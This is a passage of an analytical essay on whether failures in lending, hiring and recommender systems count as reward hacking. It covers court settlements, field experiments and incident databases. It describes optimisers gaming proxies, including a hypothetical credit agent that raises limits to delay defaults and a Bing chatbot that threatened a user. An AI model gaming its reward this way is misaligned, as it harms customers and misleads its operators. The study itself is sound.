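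Poor data can produce disparities even when a model treats every recorded fact correctly. For example, a lender might reject anyone with a default risk above 25 per cent. In one group of applicants, half have a risk of 10 per cent and half have a risk of 50 per cent. With detailed credit histories, the lender can tell the two halves apart and approve the lower-risk half. If the histories are almost empty, the best available prediction for everyone is the average of 30 per cent, and the lender rejects them all. That prediction is correct on average, so checking the model's overall accuracy for the group would not reveal the problem.

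In *How Costly Is Noise?* (2021), Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found this problem in the American mortgage market. Credit scores predicted risk less precisely for people from historically underserved groups, mainly because their credit files contained less information and only slightly because the scoring model fitted them badly. They estimated that making the scores equally precise for everyone would cut the disparities in approval by about half. A rejected applicant with no credit history can't build one by repaying a loan, which is the selective labels problem again. Chien and colleagues put the number of Americans in this position at about 26 million.

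These causes call for different remedies. Better records would help people with thin credit files but would not stop a lender from charging more to borrowers who don't compare offers.

### The Earnest settlement and the rules on discrimination

In July 2025, the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million over its lending practices. In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the Massachusetts Attorney General said the case concerned AI models that could harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, and no court has ruled on them.

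The Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, defines an AI model as "any algorithmic program or tool" that Earnest used for automated loan decisions, which covers very simple systems. Earnest's model for refinancing student loans began as a scorecard whose variables and weights people had chosen by hand. Until September 2017, one variable was the average default rate at the applicant's college. The Attorney General alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than White applicants to be penalised. A separate rule, in force until June 2023, automatically rejected anyone without at least a green card, before any assessment of whether they could repay.

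Until 2018, Earnest's staff could also overrule the scorecard. They might offer better terms to someone with a job at a leading law firm, and people with similar finances sometimes got different results. Earnest later built a model for new student loans, allegedly designed at least partly to reproduce the earlier refinancing decisions.

None of this is reward hacking. People picked the college variable and wrote the immigration rule, and neither came from a search for a higher score. Like Amazon's CV tool, the later model was built to copy past decisions, so it would also copy anything arbitrary in them. The settlement doesn't suggest that any model's score rose while its results for Earnest got worse. The Attorney General's main complaint about the models was that Earnest had not tested them for unequal effects. Earnest must now test for these every year and keep records of each model's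 predictions, the resulting decisions and any later defaults.

The allegation about college default rates relied partly on "disparate impact", the principle that a rule can be discriminatory because of its effects even if it doesn't mention race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer loans, has since removed this principle from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. It issued the rule on 22 April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments and that most commenters opposed the rule.

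The new position may not last. Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), say it is unclear whether courts will accept the bureau's reading of the Act. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing and community development association sued to overturn the rule, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

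Like the CFPB, the Federal Trade Commission and other federal agencies will no longer enforce disparate impact (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). States can still act under their own laws. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block, arguing that it pushes lenders towards decisions based on race (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

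When a lender tests for disparate impact, it examines its model's decisions by a standard other than profit or repayment. These tests were not designed to detect reward hacking, and a model could pass them while gaming its target. But if fewer lenders run them, there will be fewer records in which anyone could notice that a model had gone wrong.

### Reinforcement learning in credit

Lenders also make repeated decisions about the same customer. A lender can raise a credit limit, change a price, offer a top-up or choose when to send a reminder, then see how the customer responds. Reinforcement learning suits these decisions, and it would have more opportunities to find an exploit than a model fitted once to old loans.

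Much of the research stops short of live lending. In *Optimizing Credit Limit Adjustments Under Adversarial Goals Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Sherly Alfonso-Sánchez and colleagues trained an agent to decide whether to raise a customer's credit card limit or leave it alone. Its reward was expected profit, with revenue set against the money the lender must put aside for losses. The agent learned from a simulation based on historical data from a Latin American app company, so no customer's limit depended on its choices during training. The researchers noted that few had tried to test such methods on banking problems.

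Reinforcement learning has been used in debt collection at least once, although the debts were unpaid taxes. *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Naoki Abe and colleagues, 2010) describes a system that New York State's tax department put into use. It recommends the next step in each case to collect more over time, within limits set by staffing and by legal and business rules. Those limits also restrict what the system could do to raise its reward, even if the reward is flawed.

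Suppose a consumer lender rewards an agent for interest received and penalises it only for defaults in a loan's first six months. A customer who owes 300 is going to run out of money in month five. If the agent raises the customer's limit by 150 in month four, the customer can use the extra credit to keep up payments and default in month eight instead. The agent's score improves, but the lender loses more money and the customer ends up deeper in debt. Extending the penalty period to a full year would remove the benefit of this particular delay.

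Such a case would pass all four tests, but neither the lending studies nor the Earnest settlement documents a credit model finding and exploiting a flaw in its target. This lack of evidence is less reassuring than it would be for feeds, because outsiders can at least see what a feed shows them. Only the lender can normally see an agent's reward and a customer's full repayment history. Even Dobbie and colleagues, who had the British company's records of every loan, had to keep the exact terms of the examiners' bonus confidential.

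## Who is doing the gaming: the model, the people it scores, or the company?

Many reported cases of reward hacking pass the first three tests and fail the fourth. The score rose and the system fell short of its goal, but the optimiser did not cause the shortfall by exploiting the gap between the two. Sometimes the people a model scores had learned what it rewards and changed their behaviour accordingly. Sometimes the company knew about the harm and accepted it for revenue. To an outsider, either can look the same as an optimiser exploiting a loophole.

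### When applicants know the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this kind of strategic behaviour as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change the attributes it measures, at a cost. Contestant gets 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so Contestant will turn a rejection into an acceptance if the cost is below 2. Jury wants to judge people as they were before any change. In the paper's example, a school favours children with many books at home, because such children tend to do well. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

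The same problem can arise in hiring. Suppose a screen counts how many of a job's listed skills appear in a CV, and people who really have six or more can do the job. The effort and risk of adding a false skill, perhaps in white text that software reads but recruiters don't see, come to 0.5 for an applicant. Applicants will add up to three, because a fourth would bring the total to 2.

| Skills the applicant really has | Cut-off at 6 | Cut-off at 9 |
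|---|---|---|
| 2 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 3 | Adds 3, accepted | Rejected |
| 5 | Adds 1, accepted | Rejected |
| 6 | Accepted | Adds 3, accepted |
| 9 | Accepted | Accepted |

With the cut-off at six, the screen lets in people with three, four or five skills. Raising the cut-off to nine makes every decision correct again, but qualified people with six, seven or eight skills now have to lie to get in.

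The higher cut-off works only if each false entry is an equal burden to every applicant. A scrupulous applicant with seven skills might rate that burden at 1. She would need two false entries, for a total of 2, so she stays honest and the screen rejects her. An applicant with four skills who rates it at 0.3 adds five, for a total of 1.5, and gets in.

Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple structure, like the price of extra books, but that doing so is computationally intractable for costs in general. They also tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming or when their estimates of the spammers' costs were somewhat wrong.

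If applicants learned which skills a CV screen rewards and listed them, the employer would see rising scores and worse recruits, which are also symptoms of reward hacking. But the screen stays the same, and only the applicants are searching for ways to raise the scores. Training the screen more carefully on old CVs would not help, because the people who wrote them had no reason to list those skills.

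### Paying people in Kenya to look rich

Lenders often respond to gaming by keeping their rules secret and retraining their models on recent data. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) simulated retraining in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. A standard model's average squared error rose from 0.27 to 3,961 once people responded to it. Three rounds of retraining reduced the error to 626, then 8.4, then 4.4. A rule that allowed for people's responses from the start had an error of 1.9. The size of the first jump means little because the researchers chose how hard it was for simulated people to game the model, but the example shows that a lender might make many bad decisions while catching up.

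They then tried both kinds of rule on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. About 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had a "digital credit" loan at the time. Digital credit services judge applicants partly by how they use their phones, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so their app collected similar data and paid cash.

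In some weeks, the app paid people for a single behaviour, chosen at random, such as 3 shillings for each text they sent. For each US cent offered per text, people sent about 25 more texts a week. The same incentive to call different people during working hours increased the number they called by only half a person on average. The researchers used these responses to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Gaming was at least 2.5 times easier for the most adaptable tenth of people than for the least adaptable tenth.

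In later weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone it classed as a high earner. The standard rule added 0.625 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The rule designed to account for gaming kept most of the weight on calls but cut that penalty to 0.107 cents, because people can easily send fewer texts. Some participants saw their rule, while others knew only that they should use their phones like a high earner. Those who saw the standard rule made about 12 more calls and sent about 16 fewer texts, as it rewarded. Those who had to guess tended to do the opposite. None of these changes was statistically significant on its own.

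The effect on accuracy was clearer when the researchers combined several targets, including income and intelligence. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), reports that revealing the rule worsened the performance of standard models by 23 per cent and that of the gaming-resistant ones by 9.3 per cent.

This is unusually good evidence that the people being scored were doing the gaming. The models did not change during a challenge, and who saw the rules was random, so the extra errors must have come from people's responses. It is harder to say how much worse a real lender's decisions would get. Phone use explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in income to begin with. Participants also received money they never had to repay, which gave them more reason to change their habits than a loan of the same size would. But borrowers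 have months to learn what works, and each challenge lasted only a week.

### Clickbait as the creators' best strategy

People who make videos and posts compete for a place in the feed. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can invest in quality, tricks such as sensational headlines, or both. Both raise engagement, but tricks take less effort and make the content less enjoyable. The platform recommends whichever item would get the most engagement, provided the user would still rather see it than leave.

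Suppose tricks take no effort and a video with no added quality or tricks is worth 1 to a viewer. Each unit of quality adds 1 to that value and each unit of tricks subtracts 1, while both add 1 to engagement. A creator who makes a video with a quality of 0.5 can add 1.5 units of tricks before the viewer would rather leave. A creator who stops short of that limit risks losing the recommendation to a rival of similar quality. All the creators therefore add tricks until their videos are worth nothing to the viewer. If the platform instead picked at random among the videos people were willing to watch, creators would have no reason to use tricks or invest in quality, and the viewer would get a video worth 1.

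Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking leaves users worse off than random recommendation if they all tolerate tricks equally and a video made without effort still has some value. If users have two different levels of tolerance, either system can be better. The model also assumes that people can tell how much they will enjoy something before choosing it, which is a strange assumption for clickbait, because clickbait works by misleading people about that.

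The model by Immorlica and colleagues also casts doubt on two common ideas about reducing gaming, which are to make tricks harder and to keep the ranking formula secret. In the version with identical users, making tricks harder lowers the average quality of what people see, because creators still need tricks to compete and have less effort left for quality. The researchers suggest that publishing the formula could therefore help, since creators would no longer put effort into discovering it. In Kenya, revealing the rule made decisions worse. The two results are compatible because a creator may use the saved effort to make a better video, whereas sending fewer texts does not make a person richer.

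When users differ enough in their tolerance for tricks, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement does. Creators competing on engagement each aim at a narrow group of users, so they have little to gain from investing in quality. Ranking by engagement still picks the most engaging item available to each user, but the items it has to choose from are worse overall.

The model predicts that content with more tricks will also tend to have higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues checked this using survey data from the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, treating an author's anger as the trick and the number of likes as quality. They found a weak positive correlation of 0.13 in the engagement-ranked timeline. But likes are a questionable measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, so the correlation may just show that anger attracts likes.

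The content farms on Kuaishou design their clips to suit the recommender, so they fit this account at least as well as they fit reward hacking.

### Listeners who train their recommender

Users can also game a recommender, often to make it work better for them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, had 750 people listen to songs on a music player built for the study. After a warm-up session, the researchers gave each person one of three descriptions of how the system learned people's tastes. People told that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as people told that it mainly used listening time.

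Cen and colleagues promised only half of the participants personal recommendations at the end, to test whether people were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. That half behaved differently from the other half on almost every measure, which suggests that they were trying to improve the recommendations they would receive.

Nearly half of the participants said they did similar things on real platforms. Some ignored songs or posts they liked to avoid getting too many of the same kind, and others kept separate accounts for different moods. These are self-reports, so the true share could be higher or lower.

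A listener who skips a favourite song for this reason lowers the platform's engagement figures and gives it misleading data, but may get better recommendations. Unlike applicants who pad their CVs in the hope that the screen will misjudge them, these listeners want the recommender to get their tastes right. A company that treats both as manipulation to remove may discard some of its best information about what its users want.

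### If the company wanted attention

Some critics of the reward hacking label think no specification failed, because the optimiser did exactly what the company wanted. A company that sells advertising earns more when people spend longer on its apps. On this view, a feed that keeps a teenager awake until three in the morning has met the company's goal, and the lost sleep is a side effect.

This objection is weaker where the company also loses. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks because people were abandoning the videos they clicked on. Facebook users who saw more clickbait were more active for a month but less active after two years. Even a company that cares only about attention would count these as failures. The objection is much stronger for compulsive use, because someone who can't stop scrolling keeps seeing advertisements.

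### The trials of Meta and YouTube

Lawsuits over addictive design are a useful test of the objection because the plaintiffs try to prove what a company knew and wanted. *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Meta and YouTube lost the first personal-injury trial, in Los Angeles in March 2026, with damages of $6 million. The verdict held both companies liable for damaging the mental health of a young woman who says her addiction began in childhood. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*.

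In 2023, 29 states began a larger case against Meta, accusing it of deliberately making its platforms addictive, deceiving users about the dangers and breaking a federal law on collecting children's data. The judge mostly rejected both sides' requests to decide the case without a trial. She planned to hear it with an advisory jury, whose verdict would not bind her (Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*). Opening arguments took place on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later, before its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was due to testify.

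Meta's settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and American territories. The company will pay about $12 billion over ten years, and about $5 billion more if YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar protections for young users and match their share of the payment. Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the deal after questioning lawyers on its details. A separate agreement with Texas could bring the total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Meta's Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

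The states' account of Meta's motives, if true, would count against calling this reward hacking, because the optimiser would have done what the company wanted. The states' lawyer told the jury that Meta had hidden what it knew about harm to young people's mental health and had put profit before safety, according to Law360's *'Profits Won': States Say Meta Targeted Kids As Trial Opens*. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company designed its platforms to keep people engaged even when this could harm their mental health, and that it makes no money from people who step away.

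Meta's defence comes closer to describing a goal that its optimiser could have failed to meet. The company called its safety practices best in class, and after the settlement it said that a "safe and productive experience" for teenagers was "an absolute imperative". If Meta means this, it has a goal distinct from engagement, and serious harm to teenagers would be a failure to meet it. But Meta doesn't accept that its products failed in this way. The case therefore meets both the first and third tests only if we believe Meta about its aims and the plaintiffs about the results.

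Internal Meta figures, which Massachusetts quoted in its suit, show that far more people went without like counts when Meta hid them by default. Staff knew this, so showing the counts was a decision. The figures don't show that like counts harmed anyone, or that staff believed they did.

The Los Angeles verdict doesn't settle the question of cause either. It concerned one person's injury, so it doesn't show how common such injuries are, and it could be reached without separating what a recommender learned from what people built. Staff designed several of the features that Meta must now change for minors, such as like counts, cosmetic surgery filters and night-time notifications. If staff kept them because they won A/B tests, the company's cycle of experiments could still count as the optimiser. Showing this would require the test results and evidence that the people who approved the features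 had not understood the harm.

One objection to such verdicts is that design and content are hard to separate. Endless scrolling wouldn't keep people awake if the videos were dull, so a court that penalizes a company for the scrolling may in effect be penalizing it for the videos, which other people made and most viewers enjoy without harm. This objection is fair for a feature considered alone, but weaker for a ranking system, which chooses what each person sees next and can respond to signs that someone isn't stopping.

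The settlement leaves these disputes unresolved, since no court decided what Meta had intended. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, thinks Meta would have settled only if it felt "really exposed". But a company that expects to win may still settle to avoid the risk of a trial, so the payment is weak evidence either way. Meta still faced thousands of other cases when it settled. According to The Information's *Meta's Settlement Ends One Big Battle But the Wider Legal War Looms*, lawyers who examined the agreement said it probably won't help Meta in those cases.

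### Whose goal is the standard?

The intended goal in the boat race was clear because the researchers had no reason to hide it. A company's stated goal can differ from the one its actions suggest, and how the same harm is classified then depends on which goal counts as the intended one.

| Goal used as the standard | How harm to young users counts | What would remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's, if it wants only revenue | Side effect | Rules or penalties that make the harm expensive for the company |
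| The company's public aim of a safe product | Reward hacking if the optimiser caused it against the company's wishes; broken promises if the company knew | Better measures and limits on optimisation in one case, enforcement against false claims in the other |
| The users' own goals | A failure, whatever the company wanted | More control over the feed, or another product |

When a feed works against its users' goals, it makes more sense to say that it harmed them, and to keep "reward hacking" for a system that failed the people who built or ran it. Judging by users' goals stretches the term too far, because every product disappoints somebody and the users never set the objective that the optimiser pursued.

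A remedy can be useless if it targets the wrong party. If a company deliberately trades its users' sleep for revenue, giving its engineers a better measure of well-being changes little, because they have no reason to put it in the ranking score. A penalty has to be large enough to change the company's decision. At a hearing before the states' trial, the judge called the states' $1.4 trillion estimate "unreasonable" and Meta's $4 million figure "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*). If the optimiser has instead found a way to raise its score that the company's staff don't know about, a fine may make them look for it but won't help them find it. And if creators or applicants are doing the gaming, the operator needs signals that are harder to fake, such as the calls that the Kenyan researchers used instead of texts.

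The settlement's main restrictions on use apply whether the system learned to encourage compulsive use or the company planned it. By default, people under 18 will have a two-hour daily limit, which only a parent can lift, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. They will also be able to choose a feed without algorithms designed to encourage endless scrolling. Limiting hours reduces the gain from compulsive use but doesn't improve what teenagers see during the two hours. The payment that depends on rival companies reflects a problem with acting alone, since a teenager locked out of Instagram at midnight can open TikTok.

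A case can also change category as staff learn more. Facebook's 2018 ranking change may have begun as an honest attempt to encourage conversation. If the new weights did reward provocative posts, as some of its staff came to suspect, the early damage could have been accidental. Once managers had good evidence of the problem, keeping the weights would have been deliberate. Investigators therefore need to know both whether a problem existed and when the company learned of it.

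The settlement creates a new proxy by requiring Meta to respond to 90 per cent of teenagers' reports about potentially harmful content within six hours. The goal is presumably to protect the teenager who made the report, but a system rewarded only for speed could meet the target by dismissing reports unread.

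## How are cases documented, and what can each kind of record prove?

An investigator needs evidence from inside the system to tell whether a model, its users or a company did the gaming, and outsiders rarely have that evidence. Most of what the public knows comes from records that people made for other purposes, such as presenting a new model or winning a lawsuit. The table shows which of the four tests each kind of record can meet at best.

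| Kind of record | Goal distinct from the proxy | Rise in the proxy | Shortfall in the goal | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' engineering papers | Yes | Yes | Usually over a week or two | Yes, if engineers close the loophole and measure again |
| Leaked documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they include experiments |
| Court discovery | Yes | Yes | Mostly harm to the plaintiffs | Possible, but seldom made public |
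| Audits with test accounts or browser extensions | No | No | Only against users' stated wishes | No |
| Field experiments with the platform's help | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | The ranking's effect, but not why the system ranks that way |
| Field experiments without its help | No | In part | Yes | The ranking's effect, but not why the system ranks that way |
| Regulators' investigations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, but seldom made public |
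| Incident databases | Rarely | No | Press reports of harm | Informed guesses |

### Who decides what becomes public

Engineering papers are the best source on how an optimiser behaves. Without Kuaishou's own paper, nobody outside the company would know that OneRec's reward had risen while stay time barely moved. But the company decides what to publish, and a paper usually describes a problem because the company has found a fix. Engineers have little reason to report reward hacking they haven't fixed, and can't report what they haven't noticed. The published cases therefore probably look milder and easier to fix than the rest. The company also chooses how to measure success, so a paper could report an exploit as an improvement if it raised stay time while harming users.

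People usually leak documents because something in them looks wrong, so leaked documents tend to be damaging, though the Facebook documents also include experiments that found little or no effect on users. A leaked memo may record only one analyst's suspicion, without the replies from colleagues who disagreed. The leaked findings on engagement ranking come mostly from Facebook, so they can't show whether its feed was worse than its rivals' or its documents were just easier to get.

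Outside auditors choose their own questions and don't need the company's approval, but they see only what a feed shows. The 2023 audit of Twitter could establish that readers didn't want the political tweets they were shown, but not what Twitter wanted from its ranking or which experiments had produced the weights. People who agree to install a browser extension may differ from other users, and an extension on a computer can't record what they see in a phone app. Audits also detect harms that are visible in a list of posts, such as hostility, more easily than a gradual loss of enjoyment.

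Field experiments are better evidence of cause. A platform can supply hundreds of thousands of users and its own logs, as in the bedtime campaign, but it can also refuse an experiment that might embarrass it. Researchers without a platform's help have to recruit and pay participants, so their samples are smaller. Either way, researchers usually test a finished ranking and don't see the earlier versions the company tried and rejected.

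A contract can limit a company's influence over research on its data. Bommasani and colleagues obtained the pymetrics records under an agreement that gave the vendor no power to edit, restrict or veto their work. Non-disclosure terms protected the company's secrets, and access ended on 31 December 2025. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier published only selection rates pooled across all positions, which showed no differences that would prompt scrutiny under American rules. The independent team's figures for each type of job look worse. In architecture and engineering, the models recommended Black applicants at 65 per cent of the rate for the most selected group, although only eight such positions had enough data. A vendor that accepts these terms may be unusually confident in its product, so its results may be better than is typical in the industry.

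### What the Workday lawsuit has revealed

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents it would not otherwise publish, and the trials of Meta and YouTube made some internal evidence public. But plaintiffs ask for whatever supports their legal claims, defendants resist, and a settlement can end the process before the public sees much. Much can therefore stay hidden, as in *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known American case about AI in hiring.

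Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and every application failed. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. The speed suggests that software made the decision, but it doesn't show whether the software used a trained model or a fixed rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required licence, because either would be just as fast.

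On 29 July 2025, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Workday to list the employers that had used its AI to screen applicants. Her *Order Re Hiredscore Dispute* (2025) also extended the case to tools from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. The list helps identify who might have been affected, but it does not show how the tools score people.

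On 29 May 2026, magistrate judge Laurel Beeler ruled on more informative records. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes what the judge decided about each.

| What the plaintiffs wanted | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's data from testing its tools for bias | Refused | Workday's lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice |
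| Data on applicants to Workday's customers | Refused | Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand |
| Workday's own reports to federal agencies on its workforce | Granted | Workday uses the same AI tools, so the reports bear on what it knew about disparities |

Some of Workday's customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the applicant data, while Workday had referred them to its customers. The judge encouraged the parties to work out a solution. The workforce reports are a poor substitute for this data. The standard federal form, the EEO-1, counts employees by job category, race and sex, but doesn't record age, which is central to the case, or how any applicant scored.

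Workday had published a fact sheet mentioning that it tests for bias. The plaintiffs argued that by doing so the company had given up its right to keep the results private, but the judge disagreed. A company can therefore tell its customers that it runs tests without having to show a court the results. Maatman and colleagues, lawyers at Duane Morris, advise companies to have legal counsel direct such testing to keep it privileged. If companies follow this advice, future lawsuits may reveal even less about how well hiring tools work.

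According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday failed in June 2026 to have claims under California law dismissed. In July it failed to get an immediate appeal against a ruling that lets applicants sue over an age-related disparity without proving intent. Even if the plaintiffs win on all these points, the result might not show whether the tools game their targets. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, estimates how well an applicant's skills fit a job. Finding out whether it exploited that measure would require data on how the people it favoured performed at work, and the disputes over evidence have not been about such data.

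### Krakovna's list of examples

The best-known collection of specification gaming cases is a public spreadsheet maintained by Victoria Krakovna. She and her colleagues had collected about 60 examples by April 2020. Anyone can propose an entry through an online form.

An older copy of the list, *Specification Gaming Examples*, has 62 entries, none of which concerns recommendation, hiring or lending. Only one comes from a product on sale, the video game Elite Dangerous, in which computer-controlled ships began attacking players with extremely powerful weapons. Another entry is a borderline case because it involves a hobbyist's robot vacuum cleaner, which learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the rear.

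A copy of a later version, headed *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69 entries. The copy may be missing a few, since Hadshar counted more than 70 in 2023. Four of the 69 come from publicly released systems, and again none comes from recommendation, hiring or lending.

| Entry | What happened | Why it is a doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Bing chatbot, two entries | It insisted on a wrong date to one user and threatened another | The entries give the flawed goal as predicting the next word, and don't show that the behaviour scored better |
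| Galactica, a language model from Meta | It made up scientific papers, some under real authors' names | It may simply have lacked the ability to get facts right |
| Elite Dangerous | Ships fired weapons that combined the properties of several others | A networking fault apparently merged the weapons' data |

None of the four clearly passes the test on cause. Hadshar similarly says that people can interpret false statements by language models as either specification gaming or a lack of capability.

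The list shows that optimisers can find many kinds of exploits, but it is a poor guide to how often they do so in commercial systems. It is meant to collect behaviour that is clearly a hack, and clear hacks are much easier to recognise in a game that anyone can watch than in a credit model. OneRec produced valid codes only where they earned a reward, which would fit the list's definition well, but neither copy includes it. Both copies may be older than Kuaishou's report, and contributors would also have had to find the example deep in a long technical paper.

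### How incident databases code causes

The AI Incident Database is much larger and consists mainly of reported real-world harms. Between May and July 2026 it added 148 incidents, ending with number 1618. Atherton (2026), writing for the database, notes that how the editors work can produce pronounced clusters. That batch included a concentrated set of reports from Kosovo and several incidents involving autonomous vehicles. A rise in one type of incident may therefore mean only that an editor searched for it.

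The AI Incident Database uses three sets of categories to organise incidents, according to its *List of taxonomies*. One set classifies harm and covered 214 incidents by 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The other two are more useful here, because knowing that someone lost money or suffered an injury doesn't identify the cause.

The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page covers 988 incidents, using categories from a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Reward hacking belongs to the category "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", one of five under the heading of AI safety, failures and limitations. That heading has 261 incidents, of which 253 are in the category for systems that lacked capability or robustness. The other four categories together have at most eight incidents, less than 1 per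 cent of the 988.

Reward hacking could still cause 1 per cent or more of incidents. If a feed learned to promote false stories because they attracted clicks, coders would probably file the case under misinformation. The labels can also be wrong. For example, the database classed the CoastRunners experiment as post-deployment.

On the AI Incident Database's *GMF* (goals, methods and failures) page, annotators try to identify the technical causes of incidents. Among causes they considered almost certain, failure to generalise to new situations came first, with 68 incidents, and a tendency to generate misinformation came fifth, with 36. Among causes they considered only probable, limited data came first, with 26, and underfitting came fifth, with 15. Reward hacking is in neither top five, although 16 of the incidents involved content recommendation.

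Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, explain how annotators arrive at these causes. Annotators first identify the system's purpose, which press reports usually mention, and look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same purpose. They then infer what technology the system probably used and choose likely causes using expert knowledge. In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his Arabic "good morning" as "attack them". Reports mentioned the kind of model Facebook used but not what had gone wrong inside it. From other translation failures and known weaknesses of such models, the annotators inferred that limited and skewed training data was a likely cause.

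A procedure that uses old incidents to label the causes of new ones will tend to repeat the old labels. If few earlier incidents are labelled "reward hacking", annotators will seldom be prompted to consider it. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that outsiders seldom know the exact causes of an incident. In their first batch of 41 incidents, about half of the labels were marked as only potential.

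A separate tracker at MIT uses a language model to classify the database's reports, and carries a warning that voluntary reporting biases the sample. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight models with two human reviewers on ten incidents. On the detailed categories, where reward hacking would appear, the leading models agreed with the final human labels about as often as the two reviewers initially agreed with each other. But with only ten incidents, changing one label moves the score by ten percentage points. Only two of the incidents came from the broad group that contains reward hacking, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether the models would recognise a case. The humans and models could use only the reports, and a report that never mentions a system's objective can't show that something exploited it.

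The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an even larger monitor, which collects events from news articles. In September 2026 it listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards, including hazards that had not yet harmed anyone. Even so many entries reveal little about causes, because journalists rarely know what a system was optimised for. The count is better evidence of what the press is worried about.

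### What disclosure laws have produced

Two laws are meant to produce evidence without a leak or a lawsuit. One is the EU's Digital Services Act, which applies its strictest rules to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, regulators can require these platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their recommender systems. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator have also been able to apply for internal data to study risks to society, such as harm to children.

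The detailed rules list A/B test results among the data that researchers might request. These results could show which metric a platform used to decide on a launch and how other measures changed when that metric rose. Auditors of feeds have never had this evidence. A platform can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, and it may well do so when researchers ask for A/B test results.

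Researchers' access even to public data has led to disputes. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome to obtain. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing it.

The Commission has also used its powers to investigate addictive design. On 6 February 2026 it preliminarily found TikTok in breach of the Act over features including infinite scroll, autoplay and its personalised recommender. It said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm these features could do and had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as the time children spend on the app at night. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not a final decision.

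The Commission had studied TikTok's internal data and documents, but it did not publish the figures behind its conclusions in its announcement. Its legal question also differs from the four tests, because a platform can break the Act by failing to deal with a risk even if its recommender works exactly as the company intends. The findings may therefore be right about the harm without showing that any system gamed a score.

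New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, is narrower. It requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex and race each year, and to publish a summary. In a study published in 2024, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these disclosures from 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

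These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools, and employers largely decide for themselves whether a tool plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to cover it. An employer with an unfavourable audit has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published audits probably look better than the rest would.

Enforcement has done little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors who reviewed the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

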